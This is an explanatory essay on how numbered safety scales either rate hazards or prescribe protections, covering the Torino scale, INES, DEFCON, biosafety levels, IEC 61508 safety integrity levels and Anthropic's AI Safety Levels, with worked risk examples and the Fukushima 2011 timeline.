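# Containment and readiness levels versus hazard ratings: biosafety levels, DEFCON and AI safety levels

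## Background: five numbered scales and the two questions they answer

Organisations that deal with danger often use numbered scales. Astronomers use the Torino scale to grade the threat from asteroids that might strike the Earth. Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to grade accidents and near misses with radioactive material. The United States armed forces use defence readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, to set how alert their units should be. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, and the AI company Anthropic groups the protections around its models into AI Safety Levels.

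A level number can answer either of two questions: how dangerous is this, and what should we do about it? If a bottle of drain cleaner has a large "3" on the label, one customer might take it as a measure of how badly the liquid burns skin, and another as an instruction to wear gloves and lock the bottle away. The number alone doesn't show which reading is right. A scale that grades a danger or an event is a hazard rating, and a scale that prescribes precautions or readiness is a protection level. Some scales do both with one number.

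### From hazard to remaining risk

A hazard is something able to cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Many drain cleaners contain lye, which can burn skin and cause blindness, so a bottle of one is a hazard whether it stands open by the sink or is locked in a chest. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020), a guide for laboratories that handle microbes, similarly defines a hazard as an object or situation with the potential to harm whoever comes into contact with it.

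That contact is exposure. A laboratory worker may breathe in a microbe, swallow it, absorb it or prick a finger on an infected needle. In the kitchen, exposure may mean a splash on the hand or a toddler getting the cap off.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In WHO's glossary, a hazard becomes a risk only when someone counts both the likelihood and the consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If one use of drain cleaner in 10,000 ends with a splash in the eye, a householder who uses it twice a year can expect one splash in 5,000 years, while a caretaker who uses it 2,500 times a year can expect one every four years. The hazard and the injury would be the same for both, but the caretaker's risk is 1,250 times the householder's.

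WHO illustrates the point with a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus. The example shows that nobody can work out the risk from the virus alone, without knowing what laboratory staff will do with the vial and in what sort of room. WHO also says the vial poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood, which is not quite right. Somebody may drop the vial, and by WHO's own definition the chance of that is already a risk.

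A safeguard is any physical, technical or organisational precaution that lowers a risk (WHO calls it a "risk control measure"). A child-proof cap, a cupboard lock and a pair of goggles are physical safeguards, and a family rule against mixing drain cleaner with bleach is an organisational one. These make exposure less likely, while rinsing the eye under the tap at once makes the injury less severe. None of these safeguards makes the lye itself less corrosive. Organisational safeguards can matter more than hardware. WHO cites a review of recent laboratory infections which found that human factors, not equipment failures, caused most of the cases.

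Remaining risk is the risk left once the safeguards are in place. A parent may forget the lock one evening, or a glove may have a hole in it. WHO calls this "residual risk", and calls the risk of doing the same work without safeguards the "initial risk". The decision to go ahead depends on the remaining risk. If it is unacceptable, WHO advises adding safeguards or stopping the activity. What counts as acceptable depends partly on the expected benefit of the work. A household with a toddler might reasonably decide that clearing a slow drain isn't worth the risk of keeping drain cleaner, even locked away, and remove the hazard by using a plunger instead.

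### Levels give an order, not a quantity

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four kinds according to what one may do with their numbers. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale they also give an order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, adds equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as weight, adds a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Safety levels are usually ordinal, so arithmetic on their numbers isn't valid.

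Suppose a household grades its cleaning products by hazard: 1 for washing-up liquid, 2 for bleach and 3 for drain cleaner. The order is right, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. The household could use 1, 2 and 10 instead without losing any information, because the grades record only the order. But the averages would change. On the old numbers, a cupboard with two bottles of bleach averages 2, and so does a cupboard with one bottle of washing-up liquid and one of drain cleaner. On the new numbers, the first cupboard still averages 2 but the second averages 5.5, so the averages matched only because of the numbers chosen. Adding the grades doesn't work either, because washing-up liquid and bleach (1 + 2) do not add up to drain cleaner (3).

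The median, the middle item in the row, can still be used because it depends only on order. Stevens objected fairly mildly to computing means from numbers that give only a rank, calling it "of questionable propriety" in a passage that appears in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

INES comes closest to being an exception, because its designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Even so, averaging its levels is misleading. If a level 1 event has a severity of 10 units, a level 7 event has a severity of about 10 million. The average of the two levels is 4, which corresponds to about 10,000 units, but the average of the two severities is about 5 million units, 500 times as much.

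A higher level on the Torino scale does not always mean both greater likelihood and greater harm. Level 7 is a very close encounter with a large object that might cause a global catastrophe, while level 8 is a certain collision that would do local damage. The likelihood therefore rises from level 7 to level 8, but the harm falls. From level 8 to level 9, the harm rises and the likelihood stays the same.

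### The five scales

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how much attention a newly found asteroid deserves. The scale runs from 0 up to 10, and NASA explains that each number reflects the likelihood and consequences of a possible future impact but not the time left before it. In the vocabulary above, the Torino scale grades a risk rather than a hazard alone. For example, a huge asteroid that will certainly miss is rated 0.

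INES rates events that have already happened, from the loss of a radioactive source to a reactor accident. Member countries of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voluntarily rate events on their own territory, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The scale has seven levels of increasing severity, and a level 0 for events without safety significance. An IAEA leaflet, *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, calls levels 1 to 3 "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 "accidents".

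DEFCON's five conditions run in the opposite direction, from DEFCON 5, normal peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, maximum readiness. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes them as alert postures for use mainly between the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, and the commanders of the large combined commands. The number indicates how prepared the forces are, and it may differ between commands.

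Biosafety levels (BSLs) run from 1 to 4. Each level is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features, and higher levels are stricter. Together, these measures provide what WHO calls containment, the combination of physical design and working practices that protects staff, their surroundings and the community from exposure. The level describes the laboratory and how people work in it.

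A single company, Anthropic, created AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which also run upward and have no fixed top. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines the standards at each level as technical and operational measures for training and deploying AI models safely, so the number refers to the safeguards. According to the summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, the policy required ASL-2 for Anthropic's models of the time and ASL-3 for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses the levels to distinguish the safeguards on Anthropic's existing models, but no longer uses them to list safeguards for future ones.

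| Scale | Who uses it | Levels | Direction | What the number belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale | Astronomers who track asteroids | 0 to 10 | Higher is worse | A possible future impact |
| INES | Member states of the IAEA | 1 to 7, with 0 below the scale | Higher is worse | An event that has happened |
| DEFCON | US armed forces | 5 to 1 | Lower is more ready | The readiness of forces |
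| Biosafety levels | Laboratories that handle microbes | 1 to 4 | Higher is stricter | A laboratory's practices, equipment and building |
| AI Safety Levels | Anthropic | 1 upward, no fixed top | Higher is stricter | The safeguards on an AI model |

A 3 means something different on each of these scales. Torino 3 is a close pass with at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, though astronomers expect further observations to bring most such cases down to 0. INES 3 is the most serious level that still counts as an incident. DEFCON 3 is one step above the heightened watch of DEFCON 4 and two steps below full readiness. BSL-3 is the second strictest laboratory level.

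### Why an AI developer would want levels

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any model of the day can do. It learns how hazardous a new model is only by training it and then testing it for dangerous abilities, whereas a maker of drain cleaner knows in advance how much lye goes into the bottle. The next model may be even more capable.

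Levels are a way of deciding beforehand what to do about each possible result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that the first version of Anthropic's policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company undertook to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, but it has since made its commitments to delay depend largely on what its competitors do. Safeguards have drawbacks, which is a reason not to put the heaviest ones on everything. Some of Anthropic's are classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model replies, and they also block harmless requests. One of Anthropic's three aims for its policy is therefore that risk governance be "proportional".

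Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged from its tests that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from carrying out certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

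## How to tell a hazard rating from a protection level

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. They would get the same rating on a scale of model abilities but could get different ratings on a scale of safeguards.

A hazard rating describes a danger or an event, while a protection level prescribes precautions or readiness. Only the rating can be true or false, but people can meet a protection level or fail to meet it. A combined scale uses one number to describe a danger and prescribe the precautions for it.

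Two scales remain separate even when a rule links them. A household could grade its bottles from 1 to 3 for how badly the contents burn, number its cupboards from 1 to 3 for how well they lock, and keep every grade 3 bottle in a level 3 cupboard. It would still have two numbers, and it could also keep washing-up liquid in a level 3 cupboard. If it instead put a single number on each bottle, with 3 meaning "burns skin badly, keep locked up", it would have a combined scale. Nobody could then use the number to have the washing-up liquid locked away without also labelling it corrosive.

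Real scales rarely come with such clear labels. Three tests help to sort them.

### Improve the precautions and leave the danger alone

If the household buys a stronger lock, the bottle's hazard rating stays at 3 because the lye in the drain cleaner is as corrosive as before, but the cupboard's protection level may go up. Real scales work the same way. A town could build shelters and rehearse an evacuation without changing an approaching asteroid's rating on the Torino scale. A laboratory that rebuilds its rooms and tightens its working practices can move from biosafety level 2 to level 3.

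The precautions test, which checks whether a number changes when precautions improve, works only on the level that a place has reached. A requirement such as "This experiment needs BSL-3" stays the same however good or bad the laboratory is. Some hazard ratings also change when precautions improve, because they grade the risk that remains after precautions. A number that changes therefore needs a further test to show whether it is a hazard rating or a protection level.

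### Can someone in authority change the number by deciding to?

A commander with the right authority can move forces from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 by giving an order, but if a government simply declared that a Torino 4 asteroid was now Torino 3, the new rating would be false.

The decision test is whether someone can change the number without altering the danger or learning anything new about it. Carrying out the decision may still take work, as when a laboratory director chooses BSL-3 and needs a year of building work first.

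People also make decisions about hazard ratings, because somebody has to choose the boundaries between grades. If the household moved a boundary so that bleach counted as grade 3, every bottle of bleach would get a new number, with no change in the bleach. That decision changes what the grades mean, whereas the test applies to the number of a particular bottle while the meanings stay fixed.

### When the number and the world disagree, which is at fault?

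In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "goggles" is on the man's list but there are none in his basket, he has made a mistake in his shopping and can correct it by going back for the goggles. If "goggles" is on the detective's list but there are none in the basket, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should cross the word out. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) describes the difference as the detective altering his list and the shopper altering what is in the basket.

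The two lists could contain exactly the same words and differ only in how people use them. A record is meant to match the world, while people are meant to change the world to match an instruction. Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit". The word "goggles" could be on either list, and a bare "3" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could rate a hazard or specify the protection required.

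If new observations show that an asteroid will miss the Earth, astronomers correct its hazard rating. If the ventilation in a BSL-3 laboratory breaks down, the BSL-3 standard is still correct, and the staff must repair the ventilation or stop the work.

A protection level is an instruction, so it can be unsuitable but not false. For example, a laboratory may meet every requirement of BSL-2 while doing work that calls for BSL-3.

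People also use protection levels in reports. If an inspector writes "this laboratory meets BSL-3" and the ventilation is broken, the report is wrong. So the mismatch test applies to the number as used by the person who sets it, not to every sentence that contains it.

When one scale combines hazard and protection, a mismatch between the number and the actual protection doesn't show which to correct. Suppose a household has labeled a bottle 3 on such a scale, and the bottle is in an unlocked cupboard. Perhaps somebody should lock the cupboard, or perhaps somebody has refilled the bottle with soapy water and the number should change.

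### How one hazard rating can cover very different risks

Neither a hazard rating nor a protection level is enough on its own to work out the remaining risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) express risk as hazard divided by safeguards. Their example of a hazard is the ocean, which is much riskier to cross in a rowboat than on the liner Queen Elizabeth. More safeguards can make the risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road round the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

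They meant the equation as an illustration rather than as a formula for calculation, and it has no separate term for the activity, such as how often someone uses the drain cleaner. A version that allows for this is:

remaining risk = harm per accident × accidents per year without safeguards × share of accidents that the safeguards fail to stop

The harm per accident depends mainly on the hazard. The number of accidents depends on exposure, meaning how often and in what way people do the work. The last factor is what the safeguards fail to prevent.

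Three hypothetical workshops clean metal parts by dipping them in a tank. Workshops A and B use a lye solution with a hazard rating of 3, and a worker splashed in the eye misses 100 days of work on average. Workshop C uses a mild detergent with a rating of 1, and a worker splashed in the eye misses one day. In all three, one dip in 1,000 causes a splash towards the eyes. At protection level 1, workers wear goggles, which stop 90% of splashes. At protection level 2, they also use a tank with a lid, and the two together stop 99%.

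| Workshop | Hazard rating | Protection level | Dips per year | Splashes per year without safeguards | Splashes that reach an eye | Working days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Workshops A and B have the same hazard rating, but A's remaining risk is a hundred times B's, because A does ten times as many dips and its weaker safeguards increase the risk by another factor of ten. Workshops B and C have the same protection level, but a splash in B does a hundred times as much harm as one in C. Telling all three workshops apart therefore requires both the hazard rating and the protection level.

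The last column multiplies likelihood by harm, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, describes as an often-used definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick find this definition misleading. An accident that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years and one that kills a single person every 10 years both average 0.1 deaths a year, yet a town might prepare for them quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick therefore define risk as a full list of what could go wrong, with the likelihood and consequences of each item. They define a hazard as the same list without the likelihoods. They think no single number is enough to convey a risk, even a perfectly calculated one.

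### Safety integrity levels: calculating the protection from the danger

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives engineers a method for deciding how good an electronic safeguard needs to be. A typical safeguard is a controller that lets cooling water into a vessel when the temperature gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and level 4 is the most demanding.

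In the 1997 draft of the standard's general requirements, IEC (1997) set a band of failure rates for each level. For safeguards that rarely have to act, the bands are:

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | How many times rarer it makes the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | From 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
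| 2 | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | Over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | Over 10, up to 100 |

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the companion volume on choosing a level, explains the calculation. Engineers first estimate how often the accident would happen with no protection and how bad it would be. They then find the highest tolerable rate for an accident that bad. Dividing the tolerable rate by the unprotected rate gives the largest acceptable chance that the safeguard fails when needed, and the engineers look up that number in the bands to find the level.

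Suppose a vessel would overheat and burst once in 10 years without protection, and that the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The safeguard has to make the accident 1,000 times rarer:

(1 in 10,000 per year) ÷ (1 in 10 per year) = 1 in 1,000

A failure chance of exactly 1 in 1,000 is in level 2, at the boundary with level 3. But a designer who is told only "level 2" could build a controller that fails once in 200 times, which is also within level 2. The vessel would then burst about once in 2,000 years, five times the tolerable rate. The engineers should specify 1 in 1,000 or ask for level 3.

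The division also assumes that the safeguard fails independently of whatever causes the overheating. If the cooling system and the emergency controller share a power supply, one power cut could both start the accident and disable the protection. IEC therefore allows engineers to treat safeguards as independent only if, among other conditions, the safeguards work in quite different ways and share no parts or services whose failure could disable them all.

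A safety integrity level (SIL) is a protection level, although engineers calculate it from the danger. If the controller fails more often than its SIL allows, the engineers must improve the controller rather than lower the level. If they find that the vessel overheats every year instead of every 10 years, they need a new level, because the old one was unsuitable. The required level also depends on a decision about how much risk is tolerable. IEC says that tolerable risk depends on social and political factors, and regulators, industry and the people exposed to the danger may all have a say in it. If they decided to tolerate an accident only once in 100,000 years, the required SIL would rise to 3 with no change in the vessel.

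The precautions test works only if it is clear whether "level 2" means the level the safeguard needs or the level it has reached. IEC is developing a third edition of the standard, and according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page that tracks the text, one of the changes clarifies the difference between the required SIL and the capability that equipment has achieved.

### What a bare SIL leaves out

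Someone who hears only "level 2" can't work out the figures behind it. The table shows the bursting vessel in three situations. It also shows a second plant, where a small leak would otherwise put one worker in hospital every year.

| Case | Accidents without this safeguard | Tolerable rate | Largest acceptable chance of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting vessel | Once in 10 years | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
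| Bursting vessel with a separate relief valve | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Bursting vessel with a stricter regulator | Once in 10 years | Once in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Small leak | Once a year | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |

The bursting vessel and the small leak both need level 2, though the leak is far less harmful and its tolerable rate is ten times higher. The relief valve lowers the controller's required level to 1, but the vessel's pressure and the remaining risk stay the same. So a low level may mean a mild hazard, a rare accident, good protection from other safeguards or a regulator that tolerates more risk.

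The level number also doesn't show the unit. For safeguards that work continuously or have to act often, IEC counts dangerous failures per hour, and level 2 means between one failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours.

A safety integrity level is also incomplete without the name of its standard, because standards set levels in different ways. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) compares three standards. The IEC standard sets the level by how much the safeguard must reduce risk. A guideline for the British car industry starts from how badly a failure would affect the driver's control. A failure that would make the car uncontrollable gets level 4, and one that would only be a nuisance gets level 0. A British defence standard uses both severity and the chance of failure.

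By the definitions above, the car industry's version is a combined scale. Its level 4 describes what a failure would do and prescribes how rigorously the developers must work. A team corrects the level if it learns that the driver could still steer after the failure, but if its testing has been less rigorous than the level requires, it must improve the testing.

Redmill also objects to phrases like "a SIL 3 pump". A pump has a SIL only for the job it does in a particular system, and a level that suits one job may not suit another. An emergency communications link may be useful if it occasionally cuts out for a second, but not if it takes an hour to restart. SILs are about reliability, so they would not show which link is better. A SIL also does not cover the new dangers a safeguard creates. Redmill's example is a false fire alarm that starts a stampede in a crowded nightclub.

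The most serious mistake is to confuse following the methods for a level with reaching its failure rate. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) points out that engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) both as a target for the whole safeguard and as a label for a set of software development methods. In his example, developers wrote 200,000 lines of new code by a process that complied with level 1. From the faults they had found, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained, which in the worst case would cause a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. Level 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

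The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate may have been pessimistic. Even with an optimistic assumption, Bishop estimated only 14,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system was safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards covered many of its failures. But the developers had used the methods listed for level 1 and, as far as anyone could tell, still had not achieved its required failure rate. Bishop suggests giving the software's level a separate name.

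### A hard case: a rating that advises action

IEC's volume on choosing a level also includes a scale that seems to be partly a hazard rating and partly a protection level. It sorts accidents into four risk classes, using six grades of frequency (from "frequent" to "incredible") and four grades of consequence (from "negligible" to "catastrophic"). Class I is an "intolerable risk". Class II is undesirable, and tolerable only if reducing the risk is impracticable or would cost grossly more than it was worth. Class III is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than the improvement gained, and class IV is "negligible". These descriptions rate accidents, but they are also advice about whether to spend more on safety.

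The IEC classes grade the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The precautions test is misleading here because a better safeguard can move a plant from class I to class III, which makes the scale look like a protection level.

The decision test gives the opposite result. The people involved agree in advance which combinations of frequency and consequence belong in each class, and after that no manager can turn a class I risk into a class III risk by ordering it.

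The mismatch test shows that the scale is a hazard rating with advice attached. Suppose analysts think that a critical accident, such as one that kills a worker, is "remote", which makes the risk class III. If the plant's records then show that such an accident is "probable", the risk is class I, and the analysts correct the class. If the owners know that the risk is class I and keep the plant running anyway, they are ignoring good advice, but the class is still right.

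The IEC scale isn't a combined scale either, because its advice doesn't prescribe particular precautions. It would become one if IEC rewrote class I to mean "intolerable, so fit a level 3 safeguard", because the class number would then both describe the risk and prescribe the precaution.

The advice has nevertheless shaped the classes. A catastrophic accident that is "improbable" and a negligible one that is "probable" are both in class III, and they have little in common except that IEC recommends the same attitude to both. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the philosopher Bernard Williams calls concepts that work this way both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". For example, people can be right or wrong to call an act cowardly, and its being cowardly gives them a reason not to do it. "Intolerable risk" is another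 such concept. Wording that urges action therefore does not make a scale a protection level by itself. The Torino scale is still a hazard rating, although its wording for some levels calls for astronomers' attention.

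## Hazard ratings in use: the Torino scale and INES

Astronomers assign an asteroid a number on the Torino scale based on the chance that it will hit the Earth and the energy the impact would release. That energy depends on the asteroid's mass and speed. Doubling an asteroid's width multiplies its mass by about eight, so a modest error in the width causes a large error in the expected damage.

NASA's descriptions of levels 3 to 10 fit into a grid:

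| Damage if it hits | Chance of 1% or more | Serious but uncertain threat | Certain collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 | – | 8 |
| Regional | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Global | – | 6 or 7 | 10 |

Level 7 on the Torino scale is for a closer pass than level 6. Levels 0 to 2 cover very unlikely collisions, and level 0 also covers objects so small that they would burn up in the atmosphere. According to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, a level 1 asteroid has at most a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, but would explode with at least the force of a nuclear bomb. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies ranks asteroids on the scale, according to the Florida broadcaster WOKV's coverage of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

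### Why the number can rise before it falls

An asteroid's Torino rating usually changes because astronomers have measured its path more precisely, not because the path has changed. After a few nights of observation, they may know only that on some future date the asteroid will pass somewhere along a thin strip of space that includes the Earth. If every point on the strip were equally likely, the chance of a collision would be the width of the Earth divided by the length of the strip.

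The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if an asteroid's possible positions form a strip 1.27 million km long that includes the Earth, the chance of impact is 1%. Further observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 410,000 km and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observations shorten it to 300,000 km and leave the Earth outside, the chance drops to almost nothing.

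Asteroid 2024 YR4 went through this sequence in four weeks. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Its estimated width was 40 to 90 metres, which is enough to wreck a city. On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance of a collision passed 1%, and the asteroid was rated 3 on the Torino scale. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, but the rating stayed at 3. Two days later the estimate was 0.28%, and by 24 February it was 0.004% and the rating was 0.

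This is the usual outcome, since about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth will miss if astronomers' estimates are sound. Rayl (2005) reported that Richard Binzel, the astronomer who devised the Torino scale, compared the changing numbers to forecasts of a storm's path, which forecasters update as tracking data come in.

### Advice inside the scale and triggers outside it

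Binzel meant the Torino scale from the start to guide public concern, as his paper *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) explains. In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating so far, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*. A few months later astronomers revised the wording but kept the numbers. Levels 2 to 4 had been described as "meriting concern", and the new text described them as meriting attention by astronomers but not necessarily by the public, according to *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*.

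The current wording also advises officials. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. Governments may need to make contingency plans at level 5 if the encounter is less than a decade away, and at level 6 if it is less than three decades away. Level 7 warrants international planning. Levels 8 to 10, where a collision is certain, describe the damage and how often such impacts happen but give no advice.

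Most of this advice depends on the time left before the encounter, which the number doesn't include. If two asteroids were both at level 5, one due in eight years and the other in sixty, only the first would warrant government planning. Binzel therefore recommended that astronomers always report the date with the number.

When the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, its possible impact was less than eight years away. Under the scale's wording, it merited officials' attention because the encounter was less than a decade away. Ignoring that advice would not have made the rating wrong.

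The formal calls to act come from two international bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) consists of organisations that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that would have to deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out three triggers, which the group accepted in February 2017:

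| Action | Chance of collision | Width | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Preparation on the ground begins | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG calls the 1% threshold for warnings a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. The threshold for preparation on the ground is higher because, by the time the chance of impact reaches 10%, astronomers can work out which strip of the Earth is at risk. The size threshold is only 20 metres because an asteroid about 18 metres wide did surprising damage at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. Space missions need the longest notice because agencies may want to send one spacecraft to inspect the asteroid before they try to deflect it.

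Astronomers often know only how bright a new asteroid is, so they have to guess its width. For the mission trigger, SMPAG assumes a dark surface that reflects 3% of sunlight. An asteroid that reflected 20% would look just as bright at a width of only about 20 metres. The assumption therefore makes SMPAG more likely to plan an unnecessary mission than to miss a necessary one.

None of the triggers is based on a Torino level, and the required response can fail to match the rating. A 12-metre asteroid that would burn up in the atmosphere is rated level 0 however likely the collision is, but IAWN has to issue a warning once the chance passes 1%. A 200-metre asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 70 years could reach level 4. IAWN would issue a warning, but neither kind of planning would have to start yet.

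2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a warning, according to the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs notified every member state, and SMPAG received the news too. The chance of impact stayed well below the 10% at which preparation on the ground should begin.

### What INES rates

INES rates events, and according to the IAEA's *INES* (2009), the user's manual for the scale, national officials consider each one for three kinds of impact:

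- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses people received, or how much radioactive material escaped.
- **Barriers and controls at a facility:** for example, a reactor core that melts while the building around it holds the radioactive material in.
- **Defence in depth:** the failure of some safeguards in an event where others prevented any harm.

An event's INES rating is the highest level it reaches in any of the three areas. An event with no actual consequences can't go above level 3, however close it came to causing harm. A comparable near miss at home would be a toddler getting through an unlocked cupboard to the drain cleaner but being unable to open the cap.

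| Level | Name | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | Some safeguards weakened, with no actual consequences |
| 2 | Incident | Safeguards weakened further, or limited consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | The most serious near misses |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
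| 6 | Serious accident | Worse than level 5 but short of level 7 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Safeguards affect an event's INES level only through what happened to them during that event. A level 2 event at a power station doesn't make the station a "level 2 power station", and the IAEA advises against using INES to compare the safety of facilities or countries. Countries report minor events differently, and serious events are too rare to support a comparison.

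For levels 4 to 7, the IAEA bases the environmental rating on how much radioactive material escaped, because a quick evacuation can keep doses small even after a very large release. A rating based on dose would make such an accident look minor if the emergency response was good.

### Why emergency crews use a different scale

In the same manual, the IAEA tells officials not to confuse INES with systems for classifying emergencies, and not to use it to decide on emergency action. They also may not base the rating on the emergency action taken. A large evacuation is not a reason to raise the level, since governments sometimes evacuate people as a precaution that the release turns out not to justify.

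INES would be a poor guide to action because a provisional level usually reflects only what has already happened. The level may still be low when a reactor is about to release radioactive material. INES is also too slow to guide action. The IAEA encourages countries to report serious events within 24 hours if possible, and allows them to give a final rating later if they need more time to establish the consequences.

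The United States uses separate emergency classes for its reactors. The NRC's *Emergency Classification*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines four:

| Class | Situation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Something could reduce the plant's safety | Plant staff get ready and begin the first steps of a response |
| Alert | The plant's safety has fallen substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
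| Site Area Emergency | Major failures of systems that protect the public have happened or are likely | Staff fill the emergency centres, and evacuation crews go to their posts |
| General Emergency | Serious core damage has happened or soon will, or staff have lost control of the plant to attackers | Protective actions for the public, chosen in advance, begin |

These classes form a combined scale, because a single label describes the state of the plant and triggers a response. They also cover expected damage, so a reactor whose core will shortly be damaged is already a General Emergency, even if no radioactive material has escaped. According to the NRC, staff have 15 minutes from the first signs of trouble to choose a class, and must notify the state and county within another 15. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* confirms that American plants don't have to use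 INES for either task. The NRC sends INES ratings to the IAEA separately.

In a General Emergency, authorities can begin the first protective actions without calculating the public's likely radiation dose. They may add further measures depending on what radioactive material escapes or might escape.

### Fukushima, March and April 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A tsunami struck about 50 minutes later and knocked out most of the remaining power, and reactors 1 to 3 lost their cooling. At 16:45 the plant reported to officials that it could not inject water into reactors 1 and 2.

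The table lists the government's protective measures alongside the INES ratings, with all times in Japanese time. The evacuation times come from the IAEA's technical report on the accident and from Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

| Date and time | Protective action | INES rating |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Fukushima Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km | |
| 11 March, 21:23 | The national government orders evacuation within 3 km and sheltering indoors from 3 to 10 km | |
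| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuation zone widens to 10 km | |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuation zone widens to 20 km | |
| 13 March, 05:10 | | IAEA reports level 4 for reactor 1 |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Order to shelter indoors from 20 to 30 km | |
| 18 March | | Level 5 for each of reactors 1, 2 and 3 |
| 25 March | Voluntary evacuation recommended from 20 to 30 km | |
| 11 April | Government announces new evacuation areas beyond 20 km | |
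| 12 April | | Level 7 for the three reactors together |

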